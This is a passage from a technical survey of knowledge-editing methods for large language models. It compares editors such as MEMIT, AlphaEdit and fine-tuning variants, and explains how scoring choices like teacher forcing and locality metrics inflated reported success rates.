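| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

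The model kept nearly all of its general knowledge and most of its edits, but it gave the new answer to only about half of the reworded prompts. The reliability and generalization scores are based on the model's top choice, but Liu and colleagues' formulas don't specify whether the model generates the whole answer by itself, so these figures can't be read as success rates in ordinary use.

The low locality mostly results from the scoring. Liu and colleagues describe locality as keeping the original output, but they score a neighbor prompt as correct only when the model's top choice is the object recorded in the dataset. An unedited model often ranks another word first. On Llama 3, GRACE and SERAC scored 21.6% after 10,000 edits, although they leave the weights unchanged, and an unedited Llama-3-8B scored 21.7% in HiEdit's tests. There is no score for the unedited Qwen3-8B, so the total loss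 is unknown, but the score fell by about a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

The 91.3% also depends on how the program does the calculation. If it updates both the weights and the inverse of $A$ recursively in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors build up and reliability after 10,000 edits is only 81.2%. Recomputing the inverse each time raises it to 88.2%. To match batch editing exactly, the program has to store the sums $A$ and $B$ and recompute the whole change from the original weights after every edit. Liu and colleagues report that 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B take 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT, but they timed the less accurate recursive version.

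On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the batch-equivalent editor reached 96.4% reliability after 6,000 CounterFact edits. HSE, a 2025 editor that also takes earlier keys into account, reached 64.6%, though both reached about 98% on zsRE. RLEdit scored zero on both datasets. But in tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, who also applied one edit at a time, RLEdit had 81.6% reliability after more than 19,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B. This large gap suggests that how a baseline is set up can matter as much as the method.

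## Why reported success rates were too high (2025 and 2026)

Many of the success rates in the earlier sections come from tests that use the right answer while the model is still answering. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this raises scores by testing the same edited models twice, first with the usual scoring in editing research and then with the scoring other researchers use for question answering. Under the second, stricter method, single edits to Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

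### QAEdit

The QAEdit benchmark contains 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets: 11,313 from TriviaQA, 4,326 from SimpleQA, and 3,610 from Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question, which ROME and MEMIT require, and wrote a reworded version of the question. For example, one question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the answer is Horacio Coppola.

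QAEdit's answers are true, unlike CounterFact's, so a model may already know some of them. Yang and colleagues therefore edited each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly. In the table, FT-M is a form of fine-tuning that trains on every token of the new answer, and ROME refers to the corrected version, R-ROME.

| Editor | Llama-2-7B-Chat, usual scoring | Stricter scoring | Llama-3-8B, usual scoring | Stricter scoring |
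|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 100.0% | 56.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | – | – |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 91.0% | 12.1% |

The new questions explain little of the drop. Averaged over three models, success rates on zsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit were each about 96% under the usual scoring, but 43.8%, 55.7% and 38.9% under the stricter scoring. Excluding GRACE would raise the 38.5% average to 46%.

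### Four differences in scoring

The usual test prompts the model with only the question from the edit request. The stricter test uses an instruction to answer, then the question, then the label "A:".

Evaluators usually test the model with teacher forcing, which means they feed it the correct earlier tokens of the answer. Autoregressive decoding is a stricter test because the model has to continue from its own tokens.

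The usual test checks only as many tokens of the model's output as the right answer has, while the stricter test lets the model write until it produces a full stop, a new line or an end-of-text marker.

The usual score is the share of tokens that match the right answer, so a partly wrong answer still gets partial credit. In the stricter test, GPT-4o-mini reads the question, the right answer and the model's answer, and marks the model's answer correct or incorrect.

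Suppose someone edits a model to answer "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and each name is one token. The edit fails at the first token, where the model still gives "Albert" a higher probability than "Wilhelm".

| Token | Earlier tokens with teacher forcing | Prediction | Earlier tokens in ordinary generation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Albert (wrong) | none | Albert (wrong) |
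| 2 | Wilhelm | Conrad (right) | Albert | Einstein (wrong) |
| 3 | Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen (right) | Albert Einstein | full stop (wrong) |

Teacher forcing can inflate success rates because the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens each time the model predicts the next one. For example, the correct answer might be "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each name counted as one token, while the edited model would tell a user "Albert Einstein". The model gets the first token wrong but still scores 67% if it predicts "Conrad" after being given "Wilhelm", and "Röntgen" after being given "Wilhelm Conrad". Even a model that never learned the fact may guess "Röntgen" from those first two names.

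Teacher forcing inflates the success rate only when the score gives partial credit. If a model predicts every token correctly when given the correct earlier ones, it will also produce the whole answer by itself, as long as it always writes its most probable token. A score that requires every token to be correct would therefore be the same with or without teacher forcing.

### What each difference contributes

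Yang and colleagues varied one setting at a time to separate these effects, testing Llama-3-8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results are arranged here so that each row adds one change to the row above.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| With the prompt template | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
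| And ordinary generation | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| And a model as judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| And natural stopping | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

For every editor except GRACE, the largest drop in score comes from natural stopping, where the model ends its own output. Without the template, natural stopping cut FT-M's score from 100% to 20.2%. Adding the template raised it to 52.8%, because it helped the model finish its answer. Teacher forcing gets more attention in the paper, but without the template it changed the scores of FT-M, ROME and GRACE by less than two points.

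In the extra text, some models repeated the answer over and over, and others added irrelevant or false statements, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The judge is instructed to accept any answer that contains the target and nothing that contradicts it, so repetition alone shouldn't count as an error, though Yang and colleagues list it among the causes.

GRACE's score fell from 0.998 to 0.412 when the template was added around the question. GRACE uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token to look up edits, and the template changes that token, so the query probably fell outside the stored radius. The remaining 0.412 may not reflect any successful edits, because teacher forcing also gives unedited models partial credit. Yang and colleagues attribute GRACE's decline mainly to wrong text after a right answer, but in this experiment most of the drop came before the models were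 allowed to generate text past the answer.

### A thousand edits in sequence

When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another, average success over the three models was 9.3%. They describe this as the average without FT-M, but the figures in their table give 9.3% only with FT-M included. Without it, the average is about 3%. On Llama-3-8B, no method reached 30% when the edits were applied in batches, even when MEMIT inserted all 1,000 together.

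FT-M and ROME performed best on single edits, with MEMIT close behind. When edits were made one after another, only FT-M kept a useful share of them, with 53.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 45.4% on Mistral-7B and 22.9% on Llama-3-8B. But FT-M also damaged other knowledge, and on Llama-3-8B only 0.4% of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

### How far to trust a model as judge

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, scored the same edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three ways, using 1,000 zsRE facts:

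| Editor | Teacher forcing | Exact match in generation | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

A judge can accept a correct answer that is worded differently, which probably explains the higher scores for AlphaEdit and the unedited model. RLEdit lost 14 points, so the gap between it and AlphaEdit grew from 5.5 points to 25.5. The choice between two reasonable scoring methods can therefore affect results more than the choice between two editing methods.

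Gu and colleagues object that judging is expensive and sensitive to the wording of the judge's prompt. They also expect bias when a judge reads up to 512 tokens to check an answer of fewer than five tokens. The simpler method of exact string matching may often be enough, since it rejected very few right answers in the tests in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025). In the same paper, multiple-choice scoring on CounterFact seemed to favor MEMIT over other editors.

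### Why a few unrelated questions miss damage

Locality looked high in the single-edit tests. After a ROME or MEMIT edit from QAEdit, at least 88% of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, even with the stricter scoring. But each record has only one unrelated question, drawn at random. In the record about Grete Stern's husband, the question is when London's clock tower was built. An edit could change the model's answers about Stern's birthplace or profession without affecting its answer to that question.

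The scoring can also miss changes in the answers it does check. Locality is defined by comparing the edited model with the original one, but many papers compare the edited model with an answer from the dataset instead. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions on an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only about 33% of the model's own answers agreed with the dataset. Token accuracy with teacher forcing was 40.6% on the questions where they agreed and 37.6% on the others, so this score barely depends on whether the model's own answer matches the dataset's. Part of the reason is that teacher forcing gives the model the earlier tokens of the dataset's answer, which can make later ones easy to predict. After "Massachusetts", a model may well predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question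 was.

Liu, Xu and colleagues propose comparing the two models' predictions directly, at the last token of the question. One measure is the KL divergence between the two distributions. The other takes the $k$ most probable next tokens before and after editing, $S_k$ and $S'_k$, and computes

$$\frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{k}.$$

If four of the five likeliest tokens are the same, the overlap is 80%.

They tested the measures by varying $\lambda$, the weight that MEMIT puts on old knowledge, while inserting 2,000 zsRE facts in one batch.

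| $\lambda$ | Dataset answers, teacher forcing | Same likeliest next token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 38.5% | 100% | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4% | 82.6% | 0.05 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 43.4% | 43.6% | 0.66 |
| 150 | 42.9% | 29.4% | 1.03 |

The old score rose slightly while the model's behavior changed more and more. It was also misleading as a way to compare ten editors on zsRE. AdaEdit had the highest old score, 48.0%, but it left the most likely next token unchanged on only 13.8% of questions. MEMIT left it unchanged on 46.0%, and AlphaEdit, which is supposed to protect existing knowledge, did so on 32.6%.

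Treating these figures as a measure of forgotten facts would overstate the loss of knowledge. The measures cover only the start of the answer, and a model that once began with "The actor was" may now begin with the name. Editing thousands of short answers could cause this change. Using $\lambda$ as the reference is also somewhat circular, because $\lambda$ limits changes to the layer's output and the new measures track changes to the model's output. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that $\lambda$ doesn't fully determine locality and that the last token doesn't capture a whole answer.

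### FINE-KED: other facts about the same subject

*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduced FINE-KED, a benchmark that tests the facts a ROME-like edit is most likely to disturb. It uses pairs of facts that share a subject but differ in relation and object, such as the president and the capital of the United States. The benchmark has three levels, based on how similar the two relations are. The table compares Llama-3-8B's average score on FINE-KED with its locality score on CounterFact, which is measured on facts about other subjects.

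| Editor | Reliability on FINE-KED | Same subject, FINE-KED | Other subjects, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 80.9% | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 62.8% | 7.0% |
| MEND | 94.3% | 65.2% | 36.0% |
| ROME | 99.8% | 53.0% | 77.3% |
| MEMIT | 98.7% | 61.5% | 80.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.2% | 65.6% | 78.5% |
| DiKE | 99.1% | 70.6% | 82.8% |

ROME lost 9 points on other subjects and 28 on the edited one, which fits its use of one key for all facts about a subject. Fine-tuning and MEND lost more on other subjects than on the edited one. Fine-tuning seems to tie the new answer more to the relation, and its FINE-KED score was lowest, at 49.6%, when the two relations were most alike. RippleEdits had found similar damage on older models in 2023, but most later papers kept using CounterFact's neighbors.

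DiKE, the editor in the last row, tries to separate the facts before editing. Let $h_s$ be the hidden state at the subject's last token and $h_r$ the one at the end of the prompt. Two small trained networks compute

$$z^{\text{rel}} = f(W_1h_s + W_2h_r), \qquad z^{\text{other}} = f(W_3h_s + W_4h_r),$$

and a third recombines them into $h_s$. Training pushes the two vectors apart, and requires the model to recall the fact in question from $z^{\text{rel}}$ alone and the subject's other facts from $z^{\text{other}}$. To make an edit, DiKE searches for a change to $z^{\text{rel}}$ that produces the new answer, and recombines the vectors to get the target value.

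The weight update then adds a penalty for changing $z^{\text{other}}$ to MEMIT's objective. Leaving out the nonlinearity $f$, the solution is

$$\Delta = \big(W_3^{\top}W_3 + I\big)^{-1}\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} .$$

If $W_3$ stretches some direction by a factor of 3, the update shrinks by a factor of 10 in that direction. The term with $h_r$ cancels in the derivation, so this filter is the same for every relation. Only the search for the target value depends on the relation, and removing that part made results substantially worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Even with both parts, DiKE lost 10 points on facts about the edited subject.

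### EVK-Bench: testing without written questions

Any written benchmark covers only a few facts around each edit. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced EVK-Bench, which takes 2,000 CounterFact prompts and adds random noise to the token vectors of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt, producing 6,000 test inputs. These inputs have no right answers, so the score is the cosine similarity between the final hidden states of the original and edited models, multiplied by 100. A second score measures the same similarity on 5,000 ordinary text prompts.

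After AlphaEdit was used on GPT-2 XL, reliability on CounterFact was 99.6%, but similarity was 67.7 on noisy inputs and 75.6 on ordinary text. On GPT-J, similarity was 87.1 on noisy inputs and 83.4 on ordinary text. Liu, Chen and colleagues also added a penalty for such changes to AlphaEdit's search for target values. On Llama-3-8B, the penalty raised similarity on noisy inputs only from 83.3 to 84.4, though locality on CounterFact rose from 77.2% to 80.0%.

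The low similarities show that the edits affect more than the tested facts, but a similarity of 67.7 doesn't mean that the model has lost a third of its knowledge. Some of the change that EVK-Bench counts as damage may be desirable. A slightly noisy version of the edit prompt resembles a rewording, and the answer to a reworded prompt should change.

### The case for the older scores

A wrong answer in free generation may mean that the edit failed, that the prompt template changed the key, or that the model gave the right answer and then kept writing. Checking the new answer's probability after the original prompt shows whether the weights changed as intended. This check is useful because the causes need different remedies. FT-M scored 100% with a fixed length but 20.2% with natural stopping, because the model had learned to start with the right answer but not to stop after it.

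*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) keeps the probability-based scores because it compares each edited model before and after further fine-tuning, so their absolute level matters less. This reasoning is sound for comparing a model with itself but weaker for comparing editors, since GRACE ranked second of five on Llama-3-8B with the usual scoring and last with the stricter scoring. In either case, the older scores don't estimate how often users will get the right answer.

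### Adoption in 2026

Several papers from 2026 evaluate edits with ordinary generation. *CrispEdit* (2026) follows the protocol from the Mirage study, with and without the template, and uses teacher forcing in one table. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports scores from both teacher forcing and ordinary generation, and treats ordinary generation as a core measure. Ren and colleagues score generated answers for every method and check their scoring against human judgments on a sample.

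Other evaluations check more than whether an answer is right or wrong. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a judge scores each answer from 0 to 5 and gives zero to an answer that states the new fact and then retracts it. *CRANE* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images before answering. In its example, an edit labels a photo of a Mexican university library as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit gets a nearly perfect score under teacher forcing, but the model's reasoning contradicts it. *CRANE* therefore counts an edit as successful only if the reasoning also relies on the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) had already called for tests with negated questions.

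The change is far from complete. In April 2026, Gu and colleagues still described teacher forcing as widely used. Liu, Chen and colleagues report the standard CounterFact and zsRE scores alongside their own. Liu, Xu and colleagues reject the old locality scores but still measure reliability and generalization the old way.

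## Fine-tuning reconsidered as an editing method (2025)

In the Mirage study's sequential tests, plain fine-tuning kept more edits than any specialized editor, though it also damaged other knowledge. Most earlier papers had treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline. Some researchers now argue that it performed poorly mainly because of how those papers ran it.

### A limit on each weight

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, wanted to lower the loss on a set of changed facts while keeping the loss on all other facts nearly the same. Checking every other fact during training would cost too much, so they limited the weights instead:

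$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x} L(x;\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\theta_i - \theta_{0,i}| \le \delta \ \text{ for every weight } i .$$

The sum covers $m$ training sentences about the changed facts, and $\theta_0$ is the original model. After each gradient step, the program moves any weight outside the limit back to the limit. With $\delta = 0.001$, a weight that starts at 0.200 must end between 0.199 and 0.201.

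The limit $\delta$ controls the trade-off between learning new facts and keeping old ones. If $\delta$ is very small, the model keeps even the answers it should change, while a large $\delta$ has no effect and the model forgets. Zhu and colleagues changed 32 facts in BERT-Base, which answered 50.5% of the test questions correctly before the changes. Training only the last block without a limit gave 82.5% accuracy on the changed facts and 1.1% on the others. With the best limit, the figures were 77.8% and 43.4%. Larger sets of changes were harder, and with 512 facts, training the first block gave 72.9% and 21.1%. Adding unchanged facts to every batch didn't improve these results.

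Zhu and colleagues published no code, so later experiments, such as those in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024), used the version of fine-tuning that Meng and colleagues had written for the ROME paper. That version failed on about half of the rewordings. It also gave fine-tuning a harder task, because it trained on one fact at a time, whereas Zhu and colleagues averaged the loss over all the changed facts and had about 38 training sentences per fact in one of their datasets.

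### FT-L, FT-M and LoRA

The FT-L baseline usually trains one MLP layer under this limit, but its loss is a further weakness. According to *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), it learns only from the last token of the answer. If the answer is "Donald Trump", the model would learn to write "Trump" after "Donald" but not to begin with "Donald". *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) describes a different loss, which uses a single prediction to raise the probability of all the answer's tokens. The model would then learn to give both names a higher probability at the start of the answer, but not that "Trump" should follow "Donald".

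In tests by Yang and colleagues, FT-L scored close to zero even on CounterFact, where nearly all answers are a single token, so skipped answer tokens can't explain the result. A likelier cause is that Yang and colleagues added an end-of-text marker to every target answer. The marker is then the answer's last token, so FT-L may have trained the model only to end its output.

Researchers also use the label "FT-L" for different methods. *DynEdit* (2026) uses it for LoRA on the last layer. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses it for a version without the limit on the weights, which learned new material, though less well than ordinary fine-tuning. A low score for "FT-L" is therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

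FT-M corrects the loss. It trains on every answer token in turn and ignores the model's predictions within the prompt:

$$L = -\sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Damien de Mijolla proposed this change, according to the acknowledgments in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024).

LoRA freezes the weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W + BA$. The second MLP matrix in Llama-3-8B has 58.7 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ together have about 147,000 at rank 8. AdaLoRA gives a higher rank to the matrices that seem more important for the task. Both methods limit the rank of the change to $W$ but not its magnitude.

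### Adding paraphrases and unrelated facts

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, kept the training algorithm and changed the data. For each edit, they added 15 "paraphrases", made by putting random generated text before the prompt, and 20 unrelated facts that should stay the same. With 10,000 edits, this came to 360,000 training examples. Fine-tuning GPT-J on all of them with LoRA took 2 to 2.5 hours on eight GPUs. The table shows how each addition affected CounterFact results under the lenient scoring.

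| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Overall | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on whole sentences | 79.6% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 52.8 | 626.1 |
| Loss on the answer only | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% | 54.3 | 563.6 |
| With paraphrases | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.0% | 63.7 | 550.7 |
| With paraphrases and unrelated facts | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% | 86.5 | 352.0 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 85.8 | 619.9 |

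The paraphrases raised generalization by 30 points, partly because CounterFact's own rewordings put irrelevant text before the prompt. The unrelated facts nearly doubled locality. Since they came from the same dataset as the test prompts, they may also have taught the model how to answer such prompts. On zsRE, accuracy on unrelated questions rose to 35.6%, compared with 27.0% for the unedited model.

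The final model matched MEMIT overall but wrote much worse text. Mixing in ordinary training on Wikipedia articles at a weight of 10% restored fluency to 609.2 and lowered the overall score only to 84.8. Training only layers 3 to 5, without LoRA, raised the score to 91.1. For single edits to GPT-2 XL, however, ROME still scored higher on CounterFact, at 89.2 against 83.1. Later work extends this kind of augmentation to whole synthetic documents.

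### One fact at a time or all facts together

Yang and colleagues examined whether the order of training also contributes to fine-tuning's poor record. Most editing code trains on one request until the model has learned it, then moves to the next and never returns. They call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning it goes through the whole dataset several times and makes a small change for each example or batch.

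Yang and colleagues compared the two orders on four editors, updating the weights after every example in both cases. The table shows results for 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored the model's generated answers with the stricter method from the Mirage study. General ability is the average score on five tests, including MMLU and mathematics problems. The unedited model averaged 57.3.

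| Editor | Reliability, depth-first | Reliability, breadth-first | General ability, depth-first | General ability, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0 | 23.5 |
| FT-M | 75.3% | 99.7% | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.8% | 90.5% | 44.8 | 49.9 |
| RoseLoRA | 0.3% | 1.0% | 57.1 | 57.4 |

RoseLoRA allows so few weights to change that it learned almost nothing in either order. For FT-M, Yang and colleagues divided the edits into five groups. After depth-first training, reliability was 51% for the first group and 96% for the last, which is consistent with later edits overwriting earlier ones. After five breadth-first passes, reliability was 97% or higher for every group.

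Training repeatedly on one example also affects an answer's tokens unevenly. *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that some answer tokens are already probable before the edit. Each training step makes them even more probable while the model is still learning the harder ones.

Gangadhar and Stratos had already reached 99.9% reliability on 10,000 zsRE edits with plain fine-tuning on all of them jointly, though with teacher-forced scoring. The 2025 comparison adds a controlled test of training order, scored on generated answers.

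The remaining damage to general ability depended largely on batch size. Larger batches brought FT-M's general ability above AdaLoRA's but reduced generalization slightly. Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit to steadier gradients. Averaging the gradients of 100 examples cancels part of what is specific to each and leaves more of what they share. But with the same number of passes, a batch size of 100 also means a hundredth as many steps as a batch size of 1, so the benefit may instead come from the weights moving less.

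### Searching for the best layer

Yang and colleagues then tested which parts of a model to train. In every layer of three models, they separately trained the whole layer, its attention, its MLP, and each of two MLP matrices. For the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, this took 160 runs of 1,000 zsRE edits each.

Fine-tuning at almost every location gave near-perfect reliability. Generalization was highest when training changed early layers, roughly 3 to 8, and when it changed more weights. Models kept their general ability best when training changed later layers and when it changed only one matrix. Yang and colleagues prioritized general ability, since paraphrases can improve generalization. They chose the second MLP matrix in layer 22 for Llama-3-8B and in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the whole of layer 23 for Mistral-7B.

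Their editor, LocFT-BF, combines these locations with breadth-first training in batches. The table shows results after 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again scored on generated answers.

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | General ability | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 | 9.90 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 | 12.31 |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4 | 0.58 |
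| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 55.9 | 0.22 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 | 0.27 |

LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. It had an advantage on zsRE and some of the ability tests because the search used them, but its reliability was just as high on CounterFact and WikiBigEdit. Generalization on CounterFact was only 33.2% for Llama and 11.8% for Qwen. Adding five randomly prefixed versions of each prompt raised these figures to 50.9% and 44.9%.

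Restricting training to one location seems more important for some models than others. Yang and colleagues say that training all the weights severely damages general ability. This is true of Llama, which fell to 40.4 on zsRE, and Mistral, which fell to 16.1. But Qwen scored 59.1 with all its weights trained, slightly above its score before editing, and answered more reworded questions correctly than it did with LocFT-BF.

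In the largest test, Yang and colleagues made 100,000 zsRE edits to Qwen2.5-72B. When the model generated its answers, reliability was 99.8% and generalization was 57.6%. Its general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. On larger models, they skipped the full search and tried either the same layer number as in the 7-billion-parameter model or the layer at the same relative depth. With 1,000 edits, both choices gave at least 98.6% reliability at every size up to 72 billion parameters.

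### Whether this is still sequential editing

Breadth-first training needs every edit request, so an operator who wants to add one fact must train on the old ones again. Sequential editors such as RLEdit and UltraEdit need only the newest request, which makes the comparison in the table uneven. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT also uses information from all past edits, but it stores that information in matrices of fixed size.

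Yang and colleagues reply that real edits rarely arrive strictly one by one. If an update can't wait, the operator can add each request to the collected data and retrain. Otherwise, the operator can buffer requests and add them in small batches. The researchers consider both options practical because training is fast and the edits are few compared with the original training data.

Their timings support the second option better than the first. At 0.27 seconds per edit, training on 3,000 edits takes about 14 minutes. Retraining on the full collection after every new request would take about 14 days of computing to reach 3,000 edits, compared with about 3.5 hours if the operator retrained after every 100 requests. A single run on 100,000 edits would take 7.5 hours at the same speed, though a faster implementation needed 0.04 seconds per edit. Training only on each new buffer would keep the training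 time from growing, but it could overwrite earlier edits, and Yang and colleagues don't report a test of this.

Storage is a minor problem, since 100,000 short questions and answers take up only a few megabytes. But the operator would have to remove outdated requests, or after the next election the model would train on two different answers to who is president.

Access to all the edits can't be the only reason for the high scores. In the Mirage study, MEMIT stayed below 30% reliability on Llama-3-8B even when it inserted 1,000 facts together, though that study used different questions.

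### Independent tests in 2026

In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) compared their editor of the same name with LocFT-BF, using the official LocFT-BF code. They applied 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured locality, the share of predicted tokens that match the unedited model's under teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues had measured general ability instead.

| Editor | Dataset | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | General ability |
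|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 100% | 62.1 |
| LocFT-BF | zsRE | 99.9% | 89.2% | 51.2% | 62.1 |
| LocFT-BF | CounterFact | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| KLOD | zsRE | 99.9% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 61.4 |
| KLOD | CounterFact | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8 |

Jeong and colleagues reproduced the high reliability of LocFT-BF, including in a test on 500 CounterFact cases where the model generated its answers and scored 99.8% by exact match. They also confirmed that the method preserves general ability on zsRE, but not on CounterFact, where Yang and colleagues had measured almost no loss. Jeong and colleagues used the published settings, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

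Training on thousands of short answers can also change how a model's answers begin, so a locality of 1.9% doesn't mean that the model lost 98% of its facts. In a close variant of LocFT-BF, only 19 of the 98 points lost came from predictions that switched to a token of the edit's new answer. But the fall in general ability shows that the damage went beyond the form of the answers.

KLOD changes the loss to reduce such side effects. Suppose the model gives "Joe" a probability of 60%, "Barack" 20%, "Donald" 10%, and all other tokens 10%. The usual loss keeps raising "Donald" toward 100%, regardless of how the other probabilities change relative to one another. KLOD stops raising "Donald" at 85% and pushes the others toward their original proportions, which would leave "Joe" with 10%, "Barack" with 3.3% and the rest with 1.7%. It also penalizes changes to the model's predictions within the prompt.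 Removing the term that preserves the other tokens' proportions reduced locality on CounterFact from 44.8% to 9.2%. After 150,000 zsRE edits, KLOD's locality was around 60%, compared with roughly 30% for LocFT-BF. However, KLOD trains on all edits together, so it doesn't address the objection about sequential editing.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. For long texts, Tian and colleagues found that a fine-tuning editor called FT-UKE performed strongly even without their method of dividing the text. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares constrained fine-tuning with a version of MEMIT on LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. The MEMIT version carried new facts over to paraphrases much better, with about the same side effects.

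## Whether edited facts hold up under questioning (2023 to 2026)

Most of the tests described so far use only one question about an edited fact. In a real conversation, a user may mention the fact in passing, ask a negative question about it, or challenge the model's answer.

### Text before the question

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, put a statement of the edited fact before each of CounterFact's locality prompts. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the prompt "The Louvre is in" becomes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". With this addition, edited models often gave the new object for the neighboring subject (here, the Louvre) too, an error that the original prompts rarely revealed. Some of these errors may not come from the edit, because unedited models also tend to repeat a word they have just read.

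*Long-form Evaluation of Model Editing* (2024), by Rosati and colleagues, tested edited models by having them write whole passages. ROME and MEMIT kept the new fact fairly consistent within a passage, but they introduced more errors about other facts than other editors did. Carefully written prompts can also bring back the old answer, according to a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues cited in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*

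### Negated questions

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tests a much simpler change. One CounterFact edit switches the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it shouldn't give the same answer after "is not".

The study applied 2,000 edits in groups of 100 with nine locate-then-edit methods. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer exactly matched the new object. High scores on negated prompts are failures. NAMET is another editor by Dai and colleagues, and MEMIT-LTI is a version of MEMIT meant to reduce overfitting.

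| Editor | CounterFact, plain | CounterFact, negated | zsRE, negated | MQuAKE, negated | Wiki-CounterFact, plain | Wiki-CounterFact, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEdit | 97.4% | 76.3% | 88.6% | 63.3% | 73.9% | 8.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 73.1% | 87.5% | 53.4% | 65.4% | 4.2% |
| EMMET | 97.0% | 76.7% | 87.3% | 52.4% | 65.1% | 8.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.2% | 69.4% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% | 6.2% |
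| NAMET | 98.4% | 70.2% | 86.4% | 59.2% | 78.3% | 6.2% |
| PMET | 97.0% | 76.0% | 87.6% | 64.9% | 73.8% | 7.2% |
| PRUNE | 97.8% | 69.4% | 85.8% | 60.2% | 78.0% | 5.4% |
| RECT | 98.4% | 69.2% | 86.0% | 60.3% | 76.6% | 5.0% |
| MEMIT-LTI | 97.7% | 66.9% | 83.0% | 56.9% | 69.8% | 5.4% |

Negating the edit itself made little difference either. When MEMIT inserted negated statements from CounterFact, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", the model still gave the new object (here, "English") after "is" in 81.5% of cases.

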